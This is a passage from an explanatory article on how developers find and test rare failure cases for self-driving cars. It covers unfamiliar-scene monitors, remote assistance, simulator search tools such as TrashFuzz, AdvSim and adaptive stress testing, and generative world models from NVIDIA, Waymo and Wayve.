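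This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it doesn't remove the statistical problem. Showing that the remaining risk is low still takes either a great many miles or an assumption about the tail. A developer that searches only where it already expects trouble could also move many scenarios into the "known" row without reducing the total risk much.

### Detecting unfamiliar input while driving

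A car could survive many unknown hazards if it detected that something was unfamiliar and slowed down. A monitor can detect unfamiliar scenes by measuring how far their features lie from those in the training data. It can also compare several separately trained networks, whose outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar scenes, or look for lidar points that match no object identified in the camera image.

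Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles. In the heavy-tailed example, where a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets 147 unfamiliar scenes, the monitor would catch about 140, miss seven and raise 4,000 false alarms. Remote staff could probably handle 4,000 calls a week, but keeping the number that low is difficult. At 25 mph, a mile takes 144 seconds, so a monitor that checks once a second makes 144,000 checks in 1,000 miles and can raise only one false alarm. Even one of the best methods for finding unknown obstacles flagged about 2% of ordinary road pixels by mistake.

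Scenes of familiar objects are harder still. Koopman describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He might have driven between them, but something seemed odd and he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. A monitor that detects only unknown objects would have registered a person, a dog and a clear gap. Koopman considers detecting such cases far from solved.

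### Limiting where and when a car drives

Restricting the operational design domain, as Waymo did for flood-prone roads before it had a final remedy, protects against some cases that nobody has listed. If 2,000 of the 10,000 kinds of rare case occur only on freeways, a car that stays off freeways avoids all of them, even if its developer knows nothing about them except where they occur.

Limiting where a fleet drives does not help with rare cases that can turn up anywhere, such as odd cargo on a truck. Miles driven within that limit are also poor evidence about conditions outside it. When a fleet expands to freeways or snowy cities, it meets new kinds of rare case, so developers have to gather part of the evidence again.

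Liu and Feng suggest other ways to make dangerous events less common, such as more defensive driving and roadside sensors that show a car what its own can't detect. They warn that the extra information takes time to collect and combine, and that many existing methods of using it make decisions worse in critical moments.

### Remote assistance

A driverless car that recognises it needs help can contact a person. Waymo says its software uses remote assistance to get more information about the car's surroundings in certain challenging or uncommon situations. The company says this has been part of the design from the beginning and is one reason it could expand safely. It also says an independent audit found that its programme follows the industry's best practices and that its cars still count as autonomous.

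Koopman thinks companies understate how much depends on these people. In his view, a robotaxi is a hybrid of computer and human driver, and outside very narrow limits it can't yet provide a general service without remote help. He gives four conditions for this to be safe:

1. The car has to know when to ask.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the call. A live picture may not show whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit by the car, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
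3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds.
4. The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, because the car often can't catch them. If it asks whether a light is red and gets the wrong answer, it may drive into the junction.

The disagreement with Waymo is partly about words, because a car can do nearly all its own driving and still depend on a person for safety in a few situations. An audit of working practices also can't establish how often cars fail to request help or how often assistants answer wrongly, and those rates are needed to tell whether Koopman's conditions hold.

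Koopman goes too far when he says that every incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. Any mistake a car makes without calling for help can count as a failure to ask, even if an answer could not have arrived in time. At 40 mph, a car covers about 180 metres in ten seconds. Remote assistance therefore helps mainly where the car can stop and wait, and stopping on a freeway may itself be dangerous.

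Staffing is also a limit, because cars with the same software can get confused at the same time. Suppose each of 4,000 cars needs a minute of help every four hours. About 17 assistants could cover the average demand. If a power cut switched off the traffic lights and every car called within ten minutes, the company would need about 400 assistants. Koopman urges operators to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes.

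## How does automated search find natural failures inside a simulator?

A fleet meets rare cases only when traffic happens to produce them. In a simulator, a program can look for them directly by changing a scene step by step until the car makes a mistake. Software engineers call this kind of testing fuzzing, and most of the tools for driving use a similar loop:

1. Choose a starting scene, such as a street with a traffic light.
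2. Run the driving system through it.
3. Score how close the run came to a failure.
4. Change something in the scene, such as the position of a parked van, and run it again.
5. Keep the changes that brought a failure closer, and repeat until time runs out.

The score gives the search a direction. If a test recorded only crashes, missing a pedestrian by 20 centimetres would count the same as missing one by 20 metres. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a tool that looks for near misses in the CARLA simulator and then tries small changes to each one. It found about 2.3 times as many failures as a random approach and 38% more than an existing failure predictor.

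A search that aims only for failures will soon produce absurd scenes, such as a bin in the middle of a motorway. Designers can prevent this by forbidding changes that break certain rules, or by lowering a scene's score for unlikely changes. Rules are easy to check, but they treat common scenes and rare permitted ones alike. Penalties can distinguish the two if they are based on accurate probabilities.

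### TrashFuzz: ordinary objects in permitted places

*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TrashFuzz, a tool that follows rules to place up to seven ordinary objects, such as bins, benches, trees and hydrants, beside a road. It searches for layouts that make a car break a traffic law. It doesn't alter the objects' shapes or colours, and it needs no access to the car's neural networks.

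The team turned 12 placement rules into formulas, using Singapore's code for street works, its tree-planting guidelines and the instructions of three waste companies. A tree must stand at least 3 metres from a lamp post, for example, and a bin must leave more than 1.5 metres of footpath clear. TrashFuzz discards any layout that breaks a rule.

The score is the margin by which a run stayed within the law. If the limit is 100 km/h and the car never exceeded 90, the margin is 10. A margin of zero or below means the car has broken the law. A car can break some laws in several ways, and with one margin per law, the search would keep finding the easiest way. The team therefore split 24 Chinese traffic laws into 82 "violation goals", each with its own margin.

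TrashFuzz starts with a random layout and runs it. It then changes one object at a time and runs each new layout. When a run meets a violation goal, the tool saves the layout and crosses off the goal. For the remaining goals, it calculates how strongly each change affected the margin:

slope = change in margin / change in layout

Suppose moving a bin 2 metres cuts a margin from 10 to 4, while moving a bench 1 metre cuts it from 10 to 9. The slope is 3 per metre for the bin and 1 for the bench, so the next round builds on the bin's move.

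The team tested version 7.0 of Baidu's Apollo software in the LGSVL simulator. TrashFuzz found layouts in which Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws, including rules on traffic lights, lane changes, overtaking and turn signals. LawBreaker, an earlier tool that changes how other road users behave, had led Apollo to break 14 of the same 15. In most of the TrashFuzz cases, Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed. In a few it drove too aggressively, and in one it mistook a red light for a green one.

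The simulated camera images and lidar points looked normal, so the team attributes the mistakes to Apollo's perception. Apollo mistook bins for pedestrians or bicycles and waited for them to move. It sometimes classified two neighbouring bins as a single vehicle, or a bin and a bench as one unknown object. These errors lasted for many frames, and the later stages acted on them.

In other layouts, a few objects along the route overloaded the software that reads traffic lights. The software then reported red, yellow or green regardless of the light's real colour. This is the most dangerous of the findings, but also the hardest to generalise, because an overload depends partly on the computer, and a car with a faster one might not make this mistake. A passing glitch is unlikely, because the team ran Apollo and the simulator on separate desktop machines, kept Apollo's average delay below 0.1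 seconds and reproduced each problem at least three times.

The table shows how many of the 82 goals Apollo met on average over four rounds. For a fair comparison, the team gave LawBreaker's search method the same objects and placement rules. Each method could run about 620 tests.

| Added objects | Random layouts that obey all 12 rules | Goals met with TrashFuzz | Goals met with LawBreaker's method |
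|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 7 (no search) | 7 (no search) |
| 1 | 56.0% | 13.25 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 17.6% | 15.75 | 12 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 18 | 14 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 19.75 | 18.25 |

Apollo met about seven goals with no added objects, so it was already breaking at least one law on an ordinary street. The bins and benches therefore can't explain all of the headline figure of 15. TrashFuzz's advantage over LawBreaker's older method is also small compared with the variation between rounds. With seven objects, TrashFuzz met between 17 and 22 goals, and LawBreaker's method met between 15 and 23.

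The study doesn't compare its layouts with where bins and benches stand on real streets, so the layouts may be rare even though they obey the rules. It offers some evidence that the misreadings aren't unique to Apollo. When the team placed objects at random in front of Autoware, another open-source driving system, it sometimes misclassified a bin, mailbox or hydrant as a pedestrian. However, the team tested old versions of both systems, and Apollo 7.0 dates from December 2021.

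### Adaptive stress testing: failures that are also likely

Adaptive stress testing penalizes unlikely disturbances instead of using fixed rules. A program disturbs a system step by step and scores higher when it causes a failure with likely disturbances. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. Delecki and colleagues then applied it to lidar perception in rain.

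At each step, the program picks a disturbance, a, which has probability p(a) under a model of the weather. It receives:

- log p(a) if perception still works and the scene continues
- 0 if perception fails, which ends the game
- −α, a large penalty, if the scene ends without a failure.

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and less likely disturbances lower the score more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program scores highest by finding the failure whose whole sequence of disturbances is most probable. Because α is large, even an improbable failure scores higher than no failure.

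In a small demonstration, Delecki and colleagues gave each lidar point on one chosen car a 10% chance of disappearing. Removing a point instead of keeping it makes a sequence nine times less likely (0.1 against 0.9), so the search favors failures that remove few points. It found one that removed only 15, all from the front of the car in a single step. The detector's estimate of the car's heading then flipped by almost 180 degrees, and the prediction stage forecast that the car would drive the opposite way. An engineered attack on the same scene removed 112 points and hid the car entirely.

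The main experiment used 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long. Software added rain to the recorded lidar data by removing points, shifting them or adding false reflections. The program chose among random versions of that rain using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and spends more time on those that have scored well. Tracking failed if the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. Prediction failed if the five most confident forecasts all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Failures that also occurred without rain didn't count.

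| Added rain | Failure sought | Scenes with a failure, random search | Scenes with a failure, guided search |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 20–40 mm per hour | Tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5–15 mm per hour | Tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 5–15 mm per hour | Prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Every failure in the first two rows was a tracking failure, because the tracker lost vehicles before a forecast could go badly wrong. The guided search also found prediction failures that were more likely to occur than those found by random search. Both could make up to 2,000 attempts per scene, but the guided search took 90 minutes on average and random search took 60, so part of the guided search's lead came from extra computing time. The engineered attack found failures in 69.1% of scenes, but it removed a much larger share of the points on each vehicle and caused no prediction failures.

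In one scene, the self-driving car was waiting at a light when the car to its left started driving straight ahead. With the added rain, that car appeared to be turning into the self-driving car's lane, which could have caused needless hard braking. The experiment had no planner, so it didn't test whether the self-driving car would have braked.

The percentages are the shares of scenes in which the search found a failure within 2,000 attempts, not the chance that perception fails in a real shower. The reward can also mislead because it ranks exact sequences. If each point has a 10% chance of vanishing, a car covered by 200 points loses about 20 in a typical scan, so losing 15 is not unusual, but losing any particular set of 15 is extremely improbable. How often such a failure occurs depends on how many other patterns have the same effect, which the search doesn't count.

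Delecki and colleagues may also have missed more probable failures. In the 2019 study, deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found more probable failures than tree search and did so more efficiently.

### SimsV: searching for what perception misses

TrashFuzz scores the car's driving and finds perception errors in the process, whereas SimsV, built by Pham and colleagues, looks for perception errors first and then checks whether they matter. SimsV also tests Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL. It changes scenes by adding, removing, swapping, moving or turning road users, or by changing their speed. One version of the search favours scenes in which Apollo misses more road users, and another favours scenes that activate parts of the neural networks that earlier scenes left inactive.

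SimsV ran 1,200 tests of five seconds each. When Apollo combined camera and lidar, it detected cars in a typical test about 80% of the time but pedestrians only about 30%. The team then let the most worrying tests run for up to 45 seconds and found eight collisions, one stop for an obstacle that didn't exist, and four cases in which the car failed to reach its destination, once after hitting the pavement.

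In one collision, Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected. When the team replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo didn't crash. In another collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames over four seconds. Detection became reliable half a second before impact, too late to stop. This run would have passed a test that only required Apollo to detect the pedestrian at some point.

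Searching for scenes that activated new parts of the networks was a poor substitute for searching for missed objects. The two versions of the search placed road users in quite different positions, and greater neural activity wasn't associated with more misses. Over 300 tests, the share of the lidar network that had been active at least once rose only from 81% to 83%.

### Searching for the perception errors that do most harm

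Some perception errors barely affect driving, while others cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) left out the sensors and searched over possible detector outputs for the errors that lower standard detection scores least but still make the planner crash.

Their program first hides one vehicle from the planner for a whole run. If the car crashes, the program shortens the time the vehicle is hidden to the minimum that still causes the crash. It then restores missing detections at random and adds small errors in position and direction, keeping a change if the detection score rises and the car still crashes.

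In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause harm, even though the detection score was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the harmful sequences the program found scored above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, a strong detector, achieved on real recordings, so a developer who looked only at the score would have had no reason to worry.

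Random testing had missed these failures. Before the search, the team drew 100 sets of errors for each scenario from a statistical model of BEVFusion's usual mistakes, and none caused a crash. By the rule of three, the crash rate could still be as high as 3% per run. The harmful sequences looked plausible under the same model, but small random changes to them usually prevented the crash. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish whether the total probability of such errors is above or below a given safety threshold. Their method finds weak spots in a planner, but it doesn't find natural adversarial examples because it doesn't produce a street scene that would cause the errors.

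A newer tool has a language model choose the errors. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the model GLM-5-Turbo turns starting scenes into tests aimed at perception. The simulator has no perception software, so the tool corrupts the positions and other information that a rule-based driver receives. A language model might well suggest confusions that random changes would miss, but this set-up can't show whether a real detector would make those mistakes.

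### Changing recorded traffic and real photographs

AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues, starts with a six-second recording of real traffic and includes sensor data in the test. It changes one vehicle's path, within physical limits on steering and acceleration, and then edits the lidar data to match. It removes the vehicle's points, fills in the background, adds the vehicle in its new position and deletes any points the vehicle would now hide. The new path can't cross the one the self-driving car originally took, so at least one route without a collision remains.

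The four driving systems tested collided within five seconds in 8.5% to 20.4% of the original scenes and 25.2% to 42.2% of the altered ones. In one scene, changing a bus's path led the car to hit a crossing pedestrian. Perception scores also fell, so the altered traffic didn't only make planning harder.

These collision rates are far too high to describe real driving. Each system received one second of lidar data, planned five seconds ahead and followed that plan without using new sensor data, whereas a real car keeps updating its plan. The team also picked scenes in which the car interacted with other traffic. The comparison between original and altered scenes is more useful than either rate alone.

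Scenes that cause one system to collide may not cause another to. P3 had the fewest collisions in the original scenes, at 8.5%. It collided in 32.0% of the scenes that AdvSim had made for it, but in only 6.8% of those made for the simplest system. As with ImageNet-A, a developer would therefore need to repeat the search for each major new version of its system.

Woodlief and colleagues edit real photographs, which avoids much of the gap between simulated and real images. Their program cuts a car or person out of one street photo and pastes it into another with similar perspective and brightness, or changes a car's colour. It then updates the ground-truth labels to match. The program chooses edits at random, without a score to guide it.

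Five models that label every pixel were each tested on 150,000 edited photos. A test counted as a failure if accuracy fell by at least one percentage point, which happened 1,210 times, or in 0.16% of tests. Added cars caused 877 of these failures, added people 280 and new colours 53. In one photo, a person pasted in front of a bus led a model to label the bus as a train.

Many of the worst cases came from flaws in the editing, even though the program started with real photos. For four of the five models, the researchers judged that 47% to 75% of the photos behind the larger drops were unrealistic, for example because a car had no shadow or covered a pedestrian. The program still saves a lot of work, because a person can reject a bad photo in a few seconds.

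### New combinations, but no new objects

These searches partly address the criticism that simulated tests are closed worlds. Sun and colleagues point out that even ten places, each holding one of ten objects, allow 10 billion layouts. A search can find combinations that nobody would have thought to test, such as the particular pair of bins that Apollo mistook for a vehicle.

Automated search can only combine things that someone has already put in the simulator. SimsV found a collision with a deer because LGSVL's library includes a deer. The only other animal in the study was a turkey, so a longer search would never have produced a cow. TrashFuzz couldn't test laws about arrow signals because LGSVL has only round traffic lights, or a law about U-turns at railway crossings and in tunnels because the available maps have neither.

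Adding objects is fairly easy. TrashFuzz took its bins and benches from an online store with thousands of free models, and a developer could add many more. A search is limited more by the kinds of change it can make. TrashFuzz can move a bin and AdvSim can move a truck, but neither can load one object onto another, so neither would produce the truck carrying traffic lights.

### Do these failures happen to real cars?

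The most direct evidence comes from a test track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) took two tests that had failed in simulation and ran them eight times in total with a real car using Apollo. The car behaved unsafely in five runs. In one, it braked for a hesitating test pedestrian, inched forward repeatedly, and then hit it. The tests that were clearly safe in simulation produced no violations on the track, but one that was marginally safe did.

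This is encouraging, but with only eight runs, the results would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 25% to 90%, even if the runs were independent. The details also differed from the simulation. In one run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator, and repeats of another test gave minimum distances between 3 and 14 metres. The reality-gap review by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites other work in which simulated failures carried over only partly to physical vehicles and different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

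Testing in more than one simulator can filter out some false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators it uses. This removes failures caused by the quirks of any one simulator, but all three could share a flaw, such as road surfaces that are too clean. The filter could also discard a real failure that only the most realistic of the three reproduces.

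Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data may be a better check. In model-car experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues, this method came closest to reality. A developer could use it to replay the worst scenes from a search before building any of them on a track.

The evidence is weakest for misread objects. The track tests involved a pedestrian who hesitated, which is an ordinary sight, and the TrashFuzz and SimsV failures come entirely from simulators. The bin failures would be easy to check, because a team with an Apollo car could set out the same layout on a closed road. Checking the deer failure would require a realistic dummy, since Apollo may have missed the deer only because of how LGSVL rendered it.

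## How are new rare scenes generated from real ones?

Generative models can produce objects missing from a simulator's library and scenes a fleet has never encountered. They learn what roads, animals and weather look like from large collections of images or video, then generate new pictures on request. Most of the methods below change part of something real, such as a photo of a stop sign or a recorded drive.

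### The 2023 proposal

Amos-Binks and colleagues want developers to generate natural adversarial examples from real rare cases and add them to simulated tests. They describe two loops, one for misread objects and one for misread scenes.

The object loop starts when a deployed car mislabels something on the road. Developers give that object to a generative model, which produces a family of similar ones. If a car misread a faded stop sign, for example, the model might produce signs with more or less fading, or with shadows across them. Developers then test the perception system on the whole family, and the next object that a car mislabels starts another round.

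The scene loop starts during development and assumes that the detector usually labels objects correctly. A generative model changes the position of common objects, such as by laying a road sign on the ground, or puts them with objects they rarely appear with, such as traffic lights on a flatbed truck. These changes are based on real scenes that have confused cars.

Combining objects at random would mostly produce nonsense, such as a stop sign floating above the road. The proposed solution is to build knowledge of the physical world into the generator. A generator that represents trucks as things that carry loads could put traffic lights on a truck but would not leave them hanging in the air.

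The paper is short and reports no experiment. Newer generative models have since overtaken the two kinds it suggests, but that doesn't affect the idea. A bigger problem is that the object loop depends on somebody noticing the mistake. A car that confidently mislabels a sign doesn't flag the error, so developers may learn of it only from a collision, a complaint or a label that changes as the car gets closer.

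The scene loop could find a problem before any car encounters it on the road, but its rules have to exclude impossible scenes without excluding rare ones. For example, an elephant on a highway is physically possible, but a generator that had learned what is normal on highways might exclude it.

### Shifting the colours of a stop sign

Amos-Binks and Gilpin tried a small part of this idea in 2022, in the stop-sign experiment described earlier. They chose what to change using a knowledge graph, a collection of facts in the form "subject, relation, object". They searched for "stop sign" in ConceptNet, a large public graph of common-sense facts, which lists stop signs as red and white, found at street corners and used for stopping, among other things. Each fact suggests something to vary, and they chose colour.

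From 91 photos of stop signs, the researchers picked ten with plain backgrounds, simple colours and the sign as the main subject. The classifier, ResNet-50, has no "stop sign" category, so they accepted "street sign" as correct. For each photo, a program shifted the red, green or blue channel in up to 30 steps and checked the classifier's answer after each step.

| Channel | Photos whose label changed | Steps until the change |
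|---|---:|---:|
| Red | 10 of 10 | 3 to 6 |
| Green | 9 of 10 | 3 to 23 |
| Blue | 7 of 10 | 3 to 17 |

One of the seven photos listed as failing in all three channels may not have failed in the green one. It also showed a traffic light, which ResNet-50 identified in the original photo, and its listed label after the green shift is "stoplight". ImageNet treats "traffic light" and "stoplight" as the same category, so either the listed label is a misprint for "spotlight" or the prediction didn't change.

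The ten photos were hand-picked, and there are too few of them to estimate a failure rate. Even in a random sample, seven failures out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. ResNet-50 is also a general-purpose classifier, whereas a car's detector is trained to recognize stop signs as a separate category, and the car may also have the sign on its map.

The changes also followed the classifier's gradient, which makes them closer to an engineered attack than to fading. The knowledge graph helped choose which property to vary, but nothing limited the result to colours that real signs take on. Any errors in the knowledge would also end up in the tests. The paper itself describes stop signs as hexagons, but they have eight sides.

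Amos-Binks and Gilpin also wanted to compare the classifier with human drivers, who they expect would still stop at a slightly altered sign. They used made-up stopping rates of 95% for a careful driver and 50% for an aggressive one. Showing the altered photos to real people would help, because a photo that people also misread isn't a natural adversarial example.

### Regenerating a car's surroundings

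Zarei and colleagues, a team led from the US research organisation MITRE, leave the object alone and replace everything around it. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each of many steps, with a text prompt as a guide. The method works as follows:

1. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the car in a photo.
2. The program inverts this mask, so that it covers everything except the car.
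3. A developer writes a prompt for the new surroundings, such as an autumn scene with yellow leaves and fog.
4. The diffusion model, a version of Stable Diffusion, fills in the masked area. At each step, the program calculates how a change in the noise would affect the loss of a detector such as Faster R-CNN, and adjusts the noise to raise that loss.
5. The detector runs on the finished picture. It fails if it misses the car, gives it the wrong label or reports an object that isn't there.

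The formula for the adjustment is:

ε_optimized = ε + α · (∂L_od/∂z_t) · (∂z_t/∂ε)

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the partly finished picture at step t in the model's compressed form, L_od is the detector's loss, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The product of the two fractions is the slope of the loss with respect to the noise. Suppose raising one noise value by 1 raises a value in the picture by 0.5, and each unit of that value adds 0.2 to the loss. The slope is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and if α is 2, the program adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the noise value.

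This is the same uphill search that an attacker uses, but it changes the noise instead of the finished pixels. The diffusion model still has to turn that noise into an image like those it was trained on, so the result should look like fog or leaves rather than static. Some images still had uneven road markings or unnatural objects.

Zarei and colleagues report that 6.58% of the generated images caused a detection failure, but they don't give the total number of images. The figure may well mean 5 out of 76, since they give statistics for 76 generated images of a car. With only 76 images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. But they later analyse 81 car images that caused failures, which can't have come from a set of 76. If those 81 were 6.58% of the car images, the total would have been about 1,230.

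A more serious gap is the lack of a failure rate for images generated from the same prompts without steering. Without it, readers can't tell how many failures the detector's gradient added and how many came from the fog.

Across the 81 car images on which the detector failed, it missed an object in 46, detected one that wasn't there in 27 and gave a wrong label in 24. Some images had more than one error. Fog, rain, low contrast and autumn leaves were common in these images. In one frequent error, the detector called a car a truck when the road was visible behind the car's roof. A developer could look for the same arrangement in real footage and check whether the error occurs there too.

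In the examples shown, the detector still failed after the team recoloured the car, changed the season to winter or turned the picture into a short video. This suggests the errors didn't depend on one exact pattern of pixels, though the paper doesn't report how often they persisted.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then used a map of the areas that had most influenced the detector to write an explanation for each picture. The team didn't tell GPT-4o whether the detector had failed, and it tended to report a failure by default. For car images without a failure, only 17% of its judgements were right. The explanations may help a person think about a known failure, but they can't be used to find one.

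The method produces single camera images, with lidar planned for later. It also keeps the car's original lighting, so a car photographed by day stays lit by daylight in a night scene. A detector might fail because of that mismatch rather than because of the night.

### Editing a reconstructed drive

Scene reconstruction, a kind of simulated test, starts with a whole recorded drive. In the rebuilt scene, an engineer can delete a vehicle, turn it or give it a new path.

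This works well for studying a failure that has already happened. With a recording of the towed pickup in Phoenix, for example, an engineer could turn the pickup a few degrees further in each run, slow the tow truck, or approach from another lane, and the street would stay real. This is close to the object loop in the 2023 proposal, but it varies a traffic scene instead of an object.

Camera and lidar data are fairly easy to keep consistent here because both come from the same three-dimensional model. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reviews several systems that simulate both. One of them, NeuRAD, also models sensor details such as laser beams widening with distance and pulses that never return.

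NVIDIA's NuRec system needs synchronised cameras and a separate fitting process for every scene, and it handles walking pedestrians poorly because their shape keeps changing. Views far from the recorded route can show blur, ghost images and missing areas. NVIDIA gives the example of a right turn at a junction where the recorded car drove straight on.

A generative model can repair some of this damage. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams, its driving world model, on pairs of flawed and clean images. This model starts from the flawed rendering instead of pure noise and removes the flaws while keeping the layout and viewpoint. The repaired image looks better and is probably easier for the detector to process, but any part of the scene missing from the recording is filled in with the model's guess.

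### What goes into a driving world model

A world model generates all of the sensor data, so it doesn't need a recording of every view or a three-dimensional model of every object. NVIDIA built OmniDreams by training Cosmos, its general video model, on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. The model takes four inputs:

- an opening camera image
- a text prompt, mainly for weather, light and time of day
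- a simple moving diagram of the scene, with lane lines, signs and boxes for road users, drawn from each camera's position
- the frames it has just generated.

An engineer can take these inputs from a real drive and change one or two of them. Changing the prompt and the look of the opening image can turn a clear afternoon into a snowy one on the same street. Adding a box to the diagram can make another car cut in. In NVIDIA's examples, the unedited parts of the scene stayed much the same.

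Waymo (2026) describes similar controls for the Waymo World Model. Engineers can change how the car drove in a recording, rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. This training lets the Waymo model generate things Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant or a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 in October, with more advanced physics and more natural human motion. Waymo's description is from February and covers the version built on Genie 3.

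The Waymo World Model can also convert a video from an ordinary dashcam or phone into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded in that place.

*GAIA-2* (2025), a model from the British company Wayve, generates video for several cameras at once, based on the car's motion, the arrangement of other road users, the surroundings and the features of the road. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many, and was trained on roughly ten times as much data, according to EVMagz. James (2025) writes in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that it is meant to speed up the evaluation of Wayve's driving system. GAIA-3 can replay a real drive with the car on a different path while keeping everything else in the scene consistent (*Video Generation Models as World Models*, 2026).

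A box in a diagram gives an object's position and size but not its appearance, so boxes alone can't describe a case that is rare because of how an object looks. *M4World* (2026) lets an engineer attach a picture or a written description to each road user. For example, a box labelled "truck" could come with a picture of a truck full of traffic lights.

### Keeping the sensors consistent

A real car's sensors all record the same world, so generated data from different sensors have to match. Suppose a truck is 30 metres ahead in the generated camera images but 36 metres ahead in the lidar points. The car's software might report two vehicles, or none, which is a failure that no real road could cause. *Apollo World* (2026) warns that such mismatches can change both what a driving system perceives and what it decides.

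OmniDreams keeps its cameras consistent partly through the shared diagram, since every camera's boxes come from the same scene. It also uses attention, an operation in which each part of an image draws on information from other parts. Each camera's new frame draws on that camera's earlier frames and on the other cameras' frames from the same moment. With four cameras and eight time steps, this takes 384 comparisons instead of the 1,024 needed to compare every frame with every other, which helps the model run in real time.

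Generating lidar data takes an extra step because video models learn from flat pictures. *M4World* generates lidar data as a range map, a picture in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour, synchronised with the camera views. *Apollo World* uses a single model to produce ordinary camera images, fisheye images and lidar data. Waymo trained its model further to turn what it had learned from video into lidar data for the company's own sensors. When Waymo converts a dashcam video, the lidar data are entirely the model's estimate, because a dashcam doesn't measure distance.

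OmniDreams generates only camera images, so it can test a driving system that uses only cameras, but not one that combines them with lidar, as Waymo's does.

The generated data also have to match the particular car's cameras. *ZYT-World* (2026) lists their number, lenses, calibration, resolution and pixel statistics. If these differ from the production car's, they can cause a perception error that the real car wouldn't make.

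### How the driving system acts inside the scene

In NVIDIA's set-up, the Alpamayo driving model receives the generated images and plans a path. AlpaSim, the program that runs the simulation, moves the car along that path, moves the other traffic and passes the new scene to OmniDreams, which generates the next images. The cycle then repeats. If Alpamayo brakes, the truck ahead gets smaller in the next images.

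The cycle has a built-in delay. With four cameras, OmniDreams generates 16 frames at a time, or about 0.53 seconds of video, and AlpaSim has to fix everyone's path before each batch. A car at 40 mph travels about 9.5 metres before its driving system can respond to anything new. The delay hardly matters for a flooded road visible from far away, but it could turn a near miss into a collision when a child runs out from behind a van. NVIDIA hopes to reduce each batch to one frame.

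Whether other road users respond to the self-driving car depends on the program that moves them, not on image quality. If their paths come from a recording, the car behind will keep to its recorded path even when the self-driving car stops in front of it.

Errors can also build up from one cycle to the next. *HelloWorld* (2026), which pairs another world model with Alpamayo, identifies this as a central challenge. The driving model makes decisions from generated images, the world model continues from its own earlier images, and both move further from anything in the recording. A smudge beside the road could grow into something like a pedestrian. To reduce these errors, NVIDIA trained OmniDreams to continue from its own imperfect frames as well as from clean recorded ones.

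Memory is another limit. The four-camera version of OmniDreams directly uses only the last 32 frames, about one second, plus the opening image. A car hidden behind a bus for longer than that will reappear because it still has a box in the diagram, but it may look different. This would complicate a test based on the officer whom a Waymo car lost sight of. Unless the diagram tracked the officer the whole time, the officer might disappear from the generated scene.

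In one of Waymo's demonstrations, the company's driving system avoids a vehicle coming the wrong way. The scene begins with a real event and then switches to generated camera and lidar data. *M4World* can generate stable minute-long scenes, but its developers leave testing a driving system in them to future work.

### Can a world model produce a case that nobody listed?

World models make unusual scenes much easier to test. An engineer might only need to describe the truck carrying traffic lights, or edit it into the opening image, instead of building a new three-dimensional model of it.

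When NVIDIA's team pasted a strange object into the opening image of an OmniDreams scene, the video was often distorted. The diagram had no box for the object, so it contradicted the image. The team trained a version of the model with some of the moving boxes randomly removed from the diagrams, so it had to infer motion from the images. In the examples NVIDIA shows, objects added to the opening image moved plausibly without a box.

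An object without a bounding box is also missing from the simulator's record of the scene. If a prompt or an edited image adds an elephant, somebody has to label it in the generated video or judge the test only by how the car drove.

Someone also has to think of asking for an elephant. A world model adds details that nobody requested, but it learned them from videos, so it will mostly add what usually appears with the rest of the scene. It is probably poor at generating strange combinations unprompted, such as a row of cones with a gap that a car could drive through but shouldn't.

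Converting ordinary videos is more promising because they record rare events that an engineer might not imagine. The driver who filmed traffic lights on a truck in 2021 supplied the kind of real rare case that Amos-Binks and colleagues want to start from. A developer with a system like Waymo's could turn the clip into a test, then vary the distance, the lighting and the number of traffic lights. A collection of such videos would still favour sights that people find worth filming, so it would include few hazards like badly laid-out lane closures.

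A developer can generate a hazard without testing whether its cars respond to it correctly. In February 2026, Waymo showed a generated scene of a flooded street with floating furniture. In April, one of its cars detected flood water on a real road and drove on slowly. Waymo hasn't said whether it had tested such a scene by then, or what response would have counted as a pass.

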